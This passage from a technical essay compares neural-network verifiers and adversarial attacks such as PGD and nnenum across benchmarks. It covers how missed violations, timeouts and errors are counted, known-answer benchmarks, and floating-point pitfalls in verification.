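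The instructions that Shriver and colleagues published with their software include a case in which we can check an unknown. They ran the verifier ERAN on one ACAS Xu network and one property, and it returned unknown after 2.57 seconds. They also ran PGD on the same network and property, and it returned sat after 2.61 seconds, which means the property is false. ERAN only looks for proofs in that configuration, so unknown is the expected result for a false property, but ERAN's output alone doesn't show that the property is false.

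### How many violations did each tool miss?

Suppose that every tool ran on the same 100 instances and that every sat result is correct. PGD found violations in 85 instances on the network alone, so between 85 and 100 instances have a violation. Neurify found violations in 59, which is between 59% (if all 100 have one) and 69% (if only 85 do) of the instances with a violation.

The result from the larger decoder raises the lower limit from 85 to 95.

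| Tool | Violations found | Share found if 100 exist | Share found if 95 exist | Share found if 85 exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85 | 85% | 89% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 74 | 74% | 78% | 87% |
| BIM | 73 | 73% | 77% | 86% |
| FGSM | 71 | 71% | 75% | 84% |
| nnenum | 61 | 61% | 64% | 72% |
| Neurify | 59 | 59% | 62% | 69% |
| VeriNet | 49 | 49% | 52% | 58% |

The seven tools' counts alone leave open the possibility that PGD found every violation. The larger decoder rules that out, since PGD must have missed at least ten. The number of existing violations is the same for every tool, so the tools rank in the same order in every column, and uncertainty about that number only affects how good each tool looks in absolute terms.

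### Did the tools find the same violations?

Someone who already runs PGD may want to know whether to run Neurify as well. The totals aren't enough to decide this. On 100 instances, PGD returned sat for 85 and Neurify for 59, so both found a violation on at least 44 instances and at most 59. Neurify could therefore have found a violation on anywhere from 0 to 15 instances where PGD found none.

The two tables below show invented results for an attack and a verifier on five instances. In both tables, the attack finds three violations and the verifier finds two.

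| Instance | Attack | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sat | sat |
| 2 | sat | sat |
| 3 | sat | timeout |
| 4 | timeout | timeout |
| 5 | timeout | timeout |

| Instance | Attack | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sat | timeout |
| 2 | sat | timeout |
| 3 | sat | timeout |
| 4 | timeout | sat |
| 5 | timeout | sat |

In the upper table, running the verifier after the attack finds no additional violations. In the lower table, the attack alone misses violations on two instances, while the two tools together find one on every instance. A paper that reports only totals would give the same numbers for both tables.

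*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a large comparison of verifiers, uses two measures that distinguish such cases. One is each verifier's marginal contribution, the number of instances that would go unsolved if that verifier were removed from the set. The verifier's marginal contribution is 0 in the upper table and 2 in the lower one.

The other measure is the Shapley value, which averages what a tool adds over all possible orders of adding the tools. In the upper table, the verifier adds two violations if it comes first and none if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. In the lower table, it adds two either way, so its value is 2. In the comparison, the best verifiers mostly complemented one another, and none was consistently ahead.

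Shriver and colleagues used per-instance results from their own experiments to simulate portfolios, in which several tools run in parallel and the first answer counts. On two driving networks, the falsifiers found 82 violations, including all 33 that the verifiers found. On ACAS Xu, the falsifiers found three violations that no verifier found. Whether a second kind of tool adds anything therefore depends on the benchmark.

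Matching the seven tools' results run by run is also arbitrary. PGD's third run on a property, for example, has nothing in common with Neurify's third run except the property. It makes more sense to compare the properties on which each tool found at least one violation. Each property can contribute at most five sat results, one per run, so PGD's 85 cover at least 17 of the twenty properties and Neurify's 59 cover at least 12. Either tool could have covered all twenty. Neurify may therefore have found violations of up to three properties on which PGD always failed, or of none.

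### Errors and repeated runs

Experimenters also have to decide how to count errors. On the network alone, nnenum returned 61 sats and 39 errors. If we leave out the errors, it found a violation in all 61 remaining runs, or 100%. With DFV, it returned 64 sats, 11 errors and 25 results that the appendix lists as unknown, so it found a violation in 64 of the 89 runs without errors, or 72%. By this measure DFV made nnenum much worse, although nnenum found three more violations with DFV than without it.

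Leaving out errors is reasonable only if they occur at random. nnenum's floating point errors probably don't, because Toledo and colleagues suspect that they depend on which inputs the tool examines. The errors may therefore be concentrated on a few properties, and we can't assume that nnenum would have done as well on those as on the rest. If someone fixed the fault, nnenum's score on the network alone could be anything from 61 to 100.

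The figure of 64 out of 89 also depends on what the 25 unknowns are. If they are proofs, as claimed in the paper's text, nnenum gave a definite answer in every run that didn't crash.

Which rate to use depends on the purpose. Errors should count as failures for someone choosing a tool to install, because a crash is as useless to them as a timeout. Someone studying the algorithm behind nnenum, however, learns little about its merits from a crash. A paper can serve both readers by reporting the number of errors beside the rate.

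Repeated runs make the results look more certain than they are. If Neurify's 100 runs were independent trials, its 59 sats would give a success rate of 59% with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But the five runs on each property can be nearly identical. If they always agreed, there would effectively be only 20 trials, one per property, and the margin would be about 22 points.

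PGD found 14 more violations than FGSM, and a lead of that size could come from just three properties. Suppose it does, and the tools are equal on the other 17. If neither tool were better, all three differences would still favour the same tool one time in four. Wrongly treating the 14 runs as independent would put the chance of such a one-sided result at about one in 8,000.

Even twenty may be too many, because a counterexample to any of five type A properties is also a counterexample to a type B property. All twenty concern the same small network, so more repetitions would not show how the tools perform on another network.

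### Why timeouts are not ordinary censored data

Statisticians call an observation censored when they stop watching before the event happens. If a lightbulb is still burning after a 1,000-hour test, its lifetime is unknown but longer than 1,000 hours. Standard methods can use this lower bound, and they usually assume that every bulb fails eventually.

It is tempting to treat a timeout the same way, as a violation that takes longer than an hour to find. But if the property is true, there is no violation and no amount of time would produce one. Let v be the share of instances that have a violation, and G(t) the share of those on which the tool has found one by time t. The share of all instances with a sat result is then

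F(t) = v · G(t).

For PGD on the network alone, F is 0.85 after one hour. This fits v = 0.85 and G = 1, in which case PGD would find no more violations with more time. It also fits v = 1 and G = 0.85, in which case PGD still has 15 violations to find. A method that assumes v = 1 would predict that PGD eventually succeeds on every instance.

If F stops rising over time, the tool may have found every violation, or it may be stuck. When BIM starts at x = 0.5 on the example function f, F stays at zero even though the property is false.

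For a complete verifier, we can avoid the problem by measuring the time to any definite answer, sat or unsat. Every instance has one of these answers, and the verifier would eventually reach it given enough memory, so a timeout means that reaching the answer takes longer than an hour. This doesn't work for attacks, because they can't return unsat.

Average running times have the same problem. If we count each timeout as one hour, PGD's 15 timeouts alone bring its average to at least 540 seconds per run. FGSM's average is probably a few seconds, since it stops after one step. On this measure FGSM looks at least a hundred times better, even though PGD found more violations.

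Leaving out timeouts is no better. Troxell and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on small networks whose outputs are polynomials, raising the degree to make the problems harder. They used five instances per degree and a time limit of 300 seconds.

| Degree | Proved | Timeouts | Average time, proofs only | Average time, timeouts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 0 | 8.0 s | 8.0 s |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 8.5 s | 68.4 s |
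| 20 | 3 | 2 | 9.5 s | 129.1 s |
| 22 | 2 | 3 | 8.9 s | 187.5 s |

The average over proofs barely changes, because the difficult instances drop out of it. The average with timeouts rises, but its size depends mostly on the time limit. If the limit were 600 seconds and the same three instances still timed out, the last figure would be over 360 seconds.

### Better reporting and what it costs

The easiest improvement is to publish the result of every run. The scripts by Shriver and colleagues produce a file that lists the result and total time for each combination of problem and tool. Anyone can use such a file to work out the overlap between tools, include or exclude errors, and group repeated runs by property.

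Toledo and colleagues report only totals in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* and its appendix. However, the guide to their published software and data, *DFV Artifact*, explains how to download each tool's logs and counterexamples. The paper's Zenodo record holds 2.5 GB of files. Somebody could therefore find out how many of Neurify's violations were missed by PGD without having to run any tool. Repeating the experiment would take much more computation, since the timeouts alone used 326 hours of processor time.

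A published counterexample shows that any tool that returned unknown or timeout on the same property missed a violation. The counterexample may also violate a related property, and checking this takes a single evaluation of the network.

A graph of violations found against running time takes little extra work, as long as the tools log when they find each one, and readers can use it to choose their own time limit. For PGD, it would show whether the restarts kept finding violations throughout the hour or found almost all of them in the first few seconds. Failed runs have to stay in the denominator, or the graph will have the same fault as an average over successes.

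Researchers can also report the share of false properties for which a tool found a violation separately from the share of true properties it proved. Otherwise, a benchmark of mostly true properties makes every attack look ineffective, because there are few violations to find. Shriver and colleagues did part of this by removing problems they knew were unfalsifiable, which left 37 ACAS Xu problems.

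Scoring true and false properties separately requires knowing which properties are false. If the only evidence comes from the tools under test, the "true" group contains only properties that some verifier proved, so it underrepresents the hard ones. Properties that no tool settled belong to neither group, and a paper should count them separately. According to Troxell and colleagues, VNN-COMP treats an instance as robust if no tool has produced a valid counterexample, which may be wrong because every tool could have missed one.

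### VeriStress-GT: instances with known answers

Troxell and colleagues avoid this circularity by constructing networks for which they can prove the answer in advance. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, generates local robustness problems in which the property holds by design and which can be made gradually harder. A verifier that times out on one of these problems has failed to prove a true property, and a sat result is wrong.

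One of the nine constructions uses pairs of neurons that can't both be off. A small version has one input x between −1 and 1, and the neurons ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x). The right class's score is the larger of the two neurons' outputs, and the wrong class's score is 0. The inputs to the two neurons always add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more, and the right class always has the higher score.

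But both neurons are unstable. A verifier that bounds each one separately finds that either could be 0, so it can't rule out that both are. It has to split or use bounds that account for how the neurons are related. The benchmark uses up to 128 such pairs, and the score of the right class is the smallest of their values, so a single unproved pair prevents a proof.

Other constructions rely on different reasons for robustness:

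- For ordinary small ReLU networks, an exact but slow optimisation method computes the smallest change that alters the class. The benchmark then sets ε just below it. This construction leaves very little room for loose bounds.
- In one type of convolutional network, pairs of neurons receive the same signal s but have different biases, b and c, with b larger than c. The score adds up differences of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), which are never negative. A verifier that forgets that s is shared may conclude that they could be.
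- Another convolutional network shrinks any difference between two inputs at every layer, so the change that reaches the output is too small to alter the class.
- One construction has an opening layer that maps the whole input region to a single point. The network after it can be as large as one likes, since it only ever receives that point.

The rest include networks with attention layers, as in language models, and the polynomial networks in the table above. Troxell and colleagues built 225 instances in total and ran five leading verifiers on them with a 600-second time limit.

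| Verifier | unsat | sat (wrong) | timeout or unknown | error or unsupported | Proved, out of all 225 | Proved, leaving out errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 | 83.6% | 88.3% |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 71.1% | 86.5% |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 | 54.2% | 72.6% |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 | 45.3% | 68.9% |

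(The paper's breakdown by construction gives 105 proofs for nnenum instead of 102.) The order again depends on how we treat errors, with α,β-CROWN first if they count as failures and third if we leave them out.

The results also vary widely between constructions, which the totals don't show. On the 14 instances with paired neurons that can't both be off, PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2, while nnenum couldn't process the networks. On the 31 instances with ε just below the exact limit, NeuralSAT proved 27, nnenum 24 and the other three 19 each. nnenum is last overall largely because it supports fewer kinds of network. All five verifiers proved all 50 instances of the shrinking type, so those instances are only useful for comparing speed.

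The answers for the 22 polynomial instances are less certain than the others. Troxell and colleagues searched each region for violations from 50 random starting points and kept the instance if they found none. α,β-CROWN later proved 16 of the 22. Every verifier timed out or returned an error on the other six, so the search is the only evidence that they are safe.

These instances also show that a pattern of timeouts is easy to misread. Troxell and colleagues conclude that α,β-CROWN starts to time out as the degree rises or as the region gets closer to a violation. The effect of closeness is well supported. In a separate test with five instances per setting, α,β-CROWN proved all five at a gap of 0.005, four at 0.001 and only one at 0.0001. The degree matters in that test too, but all its degrees are even. Among the 22 benchmark instances, α,β-CROWN timed out on all four with an odd degree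 (17, 19, 19 and 21), yet it proved instances of degree 18, 20 and 22 with the same gap. Odd degrees may therefore be harder for it for a reason other than their size, though four instances are too few to be sure.

### Can we tell why a verifier timed out?

To explain timeouts, Troxell and colleagues compute five numbers for each instance, which they call its difficulty profile. None of them requires a look inside the verifier. The example function f, with the true property "f(x) is above −0.2", has this profile:

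| Quantity | Meaning | Value for f |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | The smallest gap to a violation among sampled inputs | 0.1, if the samples include x = 1 |
| Relative interval gap | How far the bound from interval arithmetic lies below that margin, divided by the margin | (0.1 + 1.1) / 0.1 = 12 |
| Unstable fraction | The share of neurons that interval arithmetic can't fix as on or off | 2/3 |
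| Local-region complexity | The logarithm of the number of different slopes among the samples | log 2, about 0.69 |
| Effective gradient dimension | Roughly how many inputs the margin depends on at once | 1 |

The interval bound is −1.1 because interval arithmetic gives f a lower bound of −1.3, which is 1.1 below the permitted minimum of −0.2. The fourth quantity is a rough guide because f has three linear pieces but only two different slopes.

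Troxell and colleagues also computed profiles for two older benchmarks. On a set of 90 problems for fully connected MNIST networks, the verifiers proved between 35 and 47. The last 16 problems have relative interval gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude more than the others, which suggests that loose bounds are the main obstacle there. In the other benchmark, oval21, at most two verifiers proved each of instances 10 to 16. Those instances have an effective gradient dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in the MNIST set. A developer might try tighter bounds for the 16 MNIST problems and better ways of choosing splits for the oval21 instances.

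The unstable fraction has little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension is small. This fits how branch and bound works, since a verifier may not need to split many of the unstable neurons if the output depends on only a few inputs.

These are correlations, and they probably look stronger than they are because Troxell and colleagues tried more than twenty other quantities and dropped many of them for predicting running times or timeouts poorly. The paper doesn't report a test of the final five on new instances. A high relative interval gap is therefore a reasonable first guess at why a verifier timed out, but checking it would require tightening the bounds and running the verifier again.

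## Does the ranking hold on other networks and properties?

In the comparison by Toledo and colleagues, every attack found violations in more runs than any verifier did, but all twenty properties concerned one small clothing classifier. The ranking varies on other networks. Attacks also found more violations than verifiers on two driving networks, but a complete verifier found more than PGD on a range of digit classifiers. On networks with only a few inputs, attacks found more in some results and verifiers found more in others.

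None of these studies ran all seven tools, and none included VeriNet. So they test the broader claim that attacks find more violations than verifiers, but not the exact order of the seven tools.

### Aircraft, driving and drone networks

Shriver and colleagues made the widest comparison in their 2021 experiments testing property reduction. They used four verifiers (Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify) and six falsifiers. The falsifiers were FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, PGD, the older L-BFGS attack, and TensorFuzz, a fuzzer that checks randomly generated inputs. Each job had one hour, up to eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory. The verifiers date from 2017 and 2018, so the results cover an early generation of these tools.

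| Benchmark | Problems | Inputs | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found by falsifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 37 | 5 | All but 3 of those that any tool found | 3 that no verifier found, and others |
| DAVE, two driving networks | 100 | 30,000 | 33 | 82 |
| MNIST, two digit classifiers | 20 | 784 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet, drone steering | 10 | 40,000 | None, could not run | 10 |
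| CIFAR-EQ, a pair of image classifiers | 291 | 3,072 | None, could not run | Some, most of them by PGD |

The verifiers did best on ACAS Xu, where Neurify often found violations faster than the falsifiers. Shriver and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the networks. The most successful falsifier there was TensorFuzz, which uses no gradients, so random search seems to cover the space of five inputs well.

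Each property of the driving networks limits the network's output for small changes to one image. BIM found 74 violations of these properties, PGD 73, FGSM 69 and TensorFuzz none. With a single step per problem, FGSM found more than twice as many violations as all the verifiers together. Restarts can't explain the attacks' lead on these networks, because PGD could restart for an hour and still found one violation fewer than BIM, which ran once.

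The gap was smaller on MNIST. The MNIST properties cover every possible image and require two classes' scores to be closer to each other than either is to a third class's score. Violations are probably common. If a network's three scores on visual noise were unrelated, each of the three gaps between them would be equally likely to be the smallest, and the property would fail on two images in three. BIM, PGD and TensorFuzz each found violations of all 20 properties. The benchmark is too easy to distinguish good falsifiers from mediocre ones, although the verifiers still missed three violations.

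The verifiers failed on DroNet and CIFAR-EQ because they didn't support the networks or properties involved. DroNet contains residual blocks, in which a layer's input also skips ahead and joins a later layer's output, and none of the verifiers could handle these. CIFAR-EQ tests whether two networks give the same answers. ReluDiff, a verifier built for comparing networks, supports only fully connected layers, and the other four couldn't handle two networks at once. These failures limited the tools' practical use in 2021, but they don't show how well branch and bound would search such networks. The CIFAR-EQ results do show that falsifiers complement one another. PGD found the most violations, but BIM, DeepFool and TensorFuzz each found a violation of at least one property for which no other falsifier found one.

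### The same properties on a network eight times larger

To test the effect of network size in the driving benchmark, Shriver and colleagues took 50 properties of a network with 10,277 neurons and applied them to the original DAVE network, which has 82,669.

| Tool | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 33 violations, 17 timeouts | No violations, out of memory |
| ERAN | No answers, no timeouts | No answers, 34 timeouts |
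| Planet | 50 timeouts | 50 timeouts |
| Reluplex | Could not run | Could not run |
| DeepFool | 44 violations | No violations |
| All falsifiers together | 44 to 50 violations | 32 to 38 violations |

(The ranges in the last row follow from the total of 82. DeepFool alone found 44 on the smaller network, so the falsifiers together found between 44 and 50 there and the rest on the larger one.)

Neurify used up its 64 GB of memory before it found any violation on the larger network, so its failure depends on the memory limit as well as the size of the network. For the falsifiers that still worked, the median time per violation rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. Computing a gradient takes longer on a larger network, so most of that time probably went into loading and preparing the problem.

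DeepFool fell from 44 violations to none on the larger network, an even larger drop than Neurify's, so the results don't show that attacks scale and verifiers don't. FGSM, BIM and PGD each found at least 19 violations on that network, so there were violations to find. Shriver and colleagues suspect DeepFool's default settings, but they didn't rerun it with others. The two networks also have different weights, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

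### A complete verifier that found more than PGD

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, had already reported the opposite ranking. Their verifier, MIPVerify, turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l (negative) and u (positive), and that y is its output. MIPVerify adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

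y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u · a,  y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

If a is 0, then y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u · a force y = 0. If a is 1, then y ≥ z and y ≤ z − l · (1 − a) force y = z. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and fixing a is the same as splitting on the neuron. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe the triangle that nnenum uses, so the solver can compute bounds before it has fixed every a.

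Stable neurons need no such variable, so it helps to identify them. MIPVerify first bounds each neuron with interval arithmetic. It then solves linear programs for tighter bounds only on neurons whose input could still be either positive or negative.

Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify and PGD on classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one local robustness property per test image. MIPVerify had a time limit of 20 minutes per image. In all eleven combinations of network and ε, it found a violation for every image on which PGD found one, and for some other images.

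On four networks with the same layout, MIPVerify settled all 10,000 MNIST test images. The researchers had trained each network to resist changes up to its own ε. Converted from percentages to images, these are the results:

| ε | Images with a violation | Already misclassified without any change | Violations found by PGD | Missed by PGD | Share missed, leaving out images already misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
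| 0.1 | 438 | 189 | 411 | 27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1,068 | 423 | 954 | 114 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 2,579 | 1,140 | 2,270 | 309 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 4,898 | 2,613 | 3,922 | 976 | 43% |

This is better evidence about missed violations than Wang and colleagues' test of the Carlini-Wagner attack, because here the answer is known for every image.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the images by the distance to their nearest violation and ran PGD from one random start on each. PGD almost always succeeded when a violation lay close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply when the nearest violation was almost ε away, presumably because only a small part of the region then leads to a violation. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose violations mostly lie just inside the limit, so that it looks robust under PGD when it isn't.

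The table can't show that a larger ε makes PGD miss more violations, because the network also changes with ε. When the nearest violation was equally far away, PGD did worse on the networks trained for a larger ε, so training also plays a part.

The comparison also favours the verifier because MIPVerify averaged between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds per image on these four networks, which is enough time for many PGD restarts. If the PGD counts also come from one start per image, PGD with restarts would probably find some of the adversarial examples it missed.

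The ranking may also depend on the choice of networks. These four were trained to minimize an upper bound on the worst loss within ε, which also makes them easy to verify. For ε = 0.1, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable per image, and MIPVerify settled more than 95% of the images without splitting. Tjeng and colleagues also trained a network with the same layout on adversarial examples from PGD. It had an average of 546 unstable ReLUs per image, and the mean verification time rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds. MIPVerify left 3% of the images undecided and found only 11 more violations than PGD.

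However, MIPVerify found 285 more violations than PGD on a classifier with a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, even though it timed out on 16% of the images.

The ranking even depends on which solver the verifier uses. MIPVerify passes its constraints to a general-purpose solver, and Tjeng and colleagues tried three on the first network in the table.

| Tool | Violations found |
|---|---|
| MIPVerify with Gurobi, a commercial solver | 438 |
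| MIPVerify with Cbc, an open-source solver | 430 |
| PGD | 411 |
| MIPVerify with GLPK, an open-source solver | 350 |

A user without a Gurobi licence who chose GLPK would have concluded that PGD is better at finding violations.

### Networks with few inputs

ACAS Xu has been the standard test for verifiers since Reluplex, but many of its violations are easy to find by chance. Das and colleagues compare the times of their sampling-based falsifier with those of nnenum and Neurify on 43 ACAS Xu instances with violations. The falsifier was slower than nnenum on two instances and slower than Neurify on two others. Neurify timed out on two instances.

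The falsifier draws 150 random inputs before it first narrows the region. On 25 of the 43 instances, it needed no more than 150 inputs on average, so plain random sampling would have done about as well. On six of those 25, the first input it tried was a violation. nnenum took 0.7 seconds on each of those six and the falsifier took less than 0.01, so the falsifier was nearly a hundred times faster but saved less than a second.

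This comparison leaves out the hardest instances. nnenum reported violations on 51 instances, and the falsifier found a violation on each of them at least once. But Das and colleagues compared times only on instances where the falsifier succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs. This excluded eight instances, on which a verifier would probably have compared best with the falsifier.

A more recent study, *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025), compares nnenum with PGD directly. It looks for unsafe behaviour in simulated machines, such as cars on a motorway, an automatic gearbox and a pair of water tanks. The method first simulates the machine many times and trains a ReLU network to predict its state from the starting state, the control inputs and the time. An attack or a verifier then searches the network for an input that leads to an unsafe state. The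 simulator checks whether the system itself behaves the same way. If it doesn't, the method excludes that input and searches again.

These networks have about 1,000 ReLUs, roughly three times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but they still have few inputs. Kundu and colleagues ran every instance ten times, with a limit of one hour and 6 GB of memory. They tried four attacks and three verifiers, and report detailed results for the fastest attack, PGD, and the fastest verifier, nnenum.

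PGD found a violation on 14 instances. nnenum found one on 11 of those and on no others. Kundu and colleagues write that nnenum was faster "in most instances", but it was faster on only six of the 11, and PGD on five, when the simulator check is included in the time. Four of nnenum's six were on the water-tank network. Counting only the search, nnenum was faster on five and PGD on six.

On the three remaining instances, nnenum timed out in every run while PGD sometimes succeeded. Kundu and colleagues conclude that neither kind of tool is more effective in general and that the two have complementary strengths. The results support using both for speed, but they don't show that nnenum finds violations that PGD misses, because PGD found one on every instance that nnenum solved.

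The study's method limits what it can show about the tools. A search can fail because the network is a poor copy of the machine, even when the verifier or attack works well. The researchers also chose each network's layout by trial and error, based on how often their method found counterexamples with it, so the networks may suit some tools better than others.

A much simpler method beat both PGD and nnenum. It trains a decision tree to predict which starting conditions come close to a violation, then simulates random cases from the region it rates most promising. PGD and nnenum apply to only 24 of the study's 37 instances, because the other properties describe behaviour over time in ways that the networks don't capture. On those 24, the decision tree method found a violation on 23 and PGD on 14. As on ACAS Xu, sampling works well when there are few inputs.

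The best tool can also depend on how the violation is used. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies repair, which alternates between finding violations and changing the network's weights to remove them. It compares a verifier that stops at the first violation with one that continues to the worst violation in the region. Stopping early consistently made repair faster on ACAS Xu networks and an MNIST network, although it often took more rounds. Falsifiers could also speed up repair significantly, but they can't replace the verifier altogether, because only a proof can confirm that the repaired network has no violations left.

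### Which factors change the ranking?

The studies differ in many ways at once, and only a few of the differences were deliberate.

| Factor | Who varied it on purpose | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | No study, for both kinds of tool | The network, the type of property and the size of the region |
| Number of neurons | Shriver and colleagues, with two driving networks | The weights |
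| Training, with the layout fixed | Tjeng and colleagues | The number of violations |
| Solver inside the verifier | Tjeng and colleagues | Nothing |
| Supported layers | No study | The whole benchmark |
| Rarity of violations | Kundu and colleagues measured it for several properties per network | The position and shape of the unsafe region |
| Attack settings | No study | The attack itself |
| Time limit | No study | Memory and hardware |

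TensorFuzz was the best falsifier with 5 inputs but found no violations with 30,000. Shriver and colleagues suggest that the number of inputs may explain this difference. However, TensorFuzz also found violations of all 20 MNIST properties, with 784 inputs. Violations may have been more common on MNIST because those properties cover every possible image, while the driving properties cover only small neighbourhoods.

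The experiment by Toledo and colleagues comes closest to a test with both kinds of tool. When they restricted the search to images from a decoder with two inputs, nnenum overtook every attack except PGD. But the decoder also added 1,592 ReLUs and removed many of the violations.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how long a complete verifier takes. Tjeng and colleagues give these averages per image for MIPVerify:

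| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

The smallest network took 20 times as long to verify as the largest. The number of unstable neurons explains part of this, but the residual network had the most and was still the fastest. The number of wrong classes the verifier can rule out from the bounds alone also matters. It ruled out an average of about seven of the nine on the residual network and none on the smallest.

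Tjeng and colleagues also changed the smallest network without removing any neurons. They replaced the 80% of first-layer weights and 25% of second-layer weights closest to zero with zero. Timeouts fell from 16% to 3% of the images, while the error rate on unchanged images only rose from 4.18% to 4.22%. A comparison between verifiers and attacks can therefore depend on training details that have little effect on accuracy.

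The size of the input region probably matters for the same reason. Toledo and colleagues tested properties that allow every pixel to take any value, so most neurons are likely to be unstable. This may be why Neurify and VeriNet often timed out on a network that probably had fewer than 100 ReLUs, while MIPVerify could handle 100,000 when the pixels changed only slightly.

Kundu and colleagues measured how rare violations are by running random simulations of each machine and counting the unsafe runs. They tested several unsafe regions on each machine, so we can compare instances that use the same network.

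| Machine and instance | Unsafe random simulations | PGD | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 3 | 2.77% | 10 of 10 runs, 5 s | 10 of 10 runs, 6 s |
| Navigation 2 | 0.07% | 7 of 10 runs, 17 s | Timeout |
| Navigation 1 | 0.003% | 5 of 10 runs, 1,096 s | Timeout |
| Oscillator 3 | 0.41% | 10 of 10 runs, 72 s | 6 of 10 runs, 24 s |
| Oscillator 2 | 0.29% | Out of memory | Timeout |
| Oscillator 1 | 0.15% | 10 of 10 runs, 0.5 s | 10 of 10 runs, 2 s |

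On the navigation problem, both tools and nnenum did worse when violations were rarer. Kundu and colleagues base their remark about hard instances on cases like these. On the oscillator, however, the instance with the rarest violations was the easiest for both tools. In Kundu and colleagues' cruise-control example, none of the random simulations was unsafe, yet both tools found a violation in every run in under two seconds. Rarity measures how hard an instance is for random sampling. Following the gradient can reach a rare violation quickly if it points towards the violation from most starting points.

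The effect of attack settings is almost untested. An easy first test would be to rerun DeepFool with other settings on the 50 properties of the larger driving network, where its sharp drop in performance could be due to the method or to a single parameter.

Changing only the time limit can reverse a ranking. Kundu and colleagues allowed an hour per run, and PGD found violations on 14 of their instances while nnenum found them on 11. Judging by the average times, a one-minute limit would have reduced these counts to eight for PGD and ten for nnenum, though individual runs could differ. PGD needed the extra time mainly on the water tanks, where it took up to 997 seconds to find violations that nnenum found in about four.

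## Can a reported sat or unsat be wrong?

Both can be wrong, but a wrong sat is much easier to catch. A sat result comes with an input that anyone can check by running the network once. An unsat result applies to every input in the region, and verifiers usually return only the verdict. Rerunning the same tool would repeat any mistake in it.

A verifier could also write out its proof for a separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. Such proofs may be very long, since most computer scientists believe that "no" answers to NP-complete problems don't always have short proofs.

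### A violation that depends on the order of addition

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it on floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, the usual format for networks, neighbouring numbers between 512 and 1,024 are about 0.00006 apart. The computer rounds anything in between to the nearest one.

Suppose the last step of a network adds the terms 1,000, 0.00002, −1,000 and −0.00001, and the property requires the sum to be above 0. The exact sum is 0.00001, so there is no violation. Two runtimes (programs that execute the network) may add the terms in different orders:

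| Step | First runtime | Second runtime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with 1,000 | Start with 1,000 |
| 2 | Add 0.00002, which rounds back to 1,000 | Subtract 1,000, leaving 0 |
| 3 | Subtract 1,000, leaving 0 | Add 0.00002, giving 0.00002 |
| 4 | Subtract 0.00001, giving −0.00001 | Subtract 0.00001, giving 0.00001 |
| Result | Violation | No violation |

A tool that uses the first runtime finds a violation of 0.00001 that disappears in the second runtime. With terms near 1 instead of 1,000, the rounding errors would be about 500 times smaller, so most violations aren't this sensitive to rounding.

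The ONNX format doesn't necessarily fix the order of operations. Manino and colleagues therefore translated two sets of VNN-COMP problems into C code, which does fix it, and reran the known counterexamples. On 2 of the 208 problems with a reported violation, none of the counterexamples (five for one problem and six for the other) still worked. So about 1% of the reported violations in these two sets depended on the implementation.

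Rounding can also make a correct proof misleading. The function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, and a verifier that reasons about real numbers can prove this. But Manino and colleagues show that in single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input should give 16.00000286, but the computer rounds this up to 16.00000381, so the denominator is too large and the result is too small.

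### Misread properties and invalid counterexamples

A verifier can also prove the wrong statement if it parses the property incorrectly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the VNN-LIB format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in small ways. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with parsers for several programming languages.

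Even confusing < with ≤ can reverse a verdict. The lowest value of the example function f is −0.1, at x = 1, so the property "f(x) is at least −0.1" is true. A violation would need f(x) < −0.1. If a parser reads this as f(x) ≤ −0.1, the verifier returns sat with x = 1, and checking that input against the original property reveals the mistake. The property "f(x) is above −0.1" is false, because f(x) ≤ −0.1 holds at x = 1. If a parser reads that condition as f(x) < −0.1, the verifier returns unsat, which gives no input to check.

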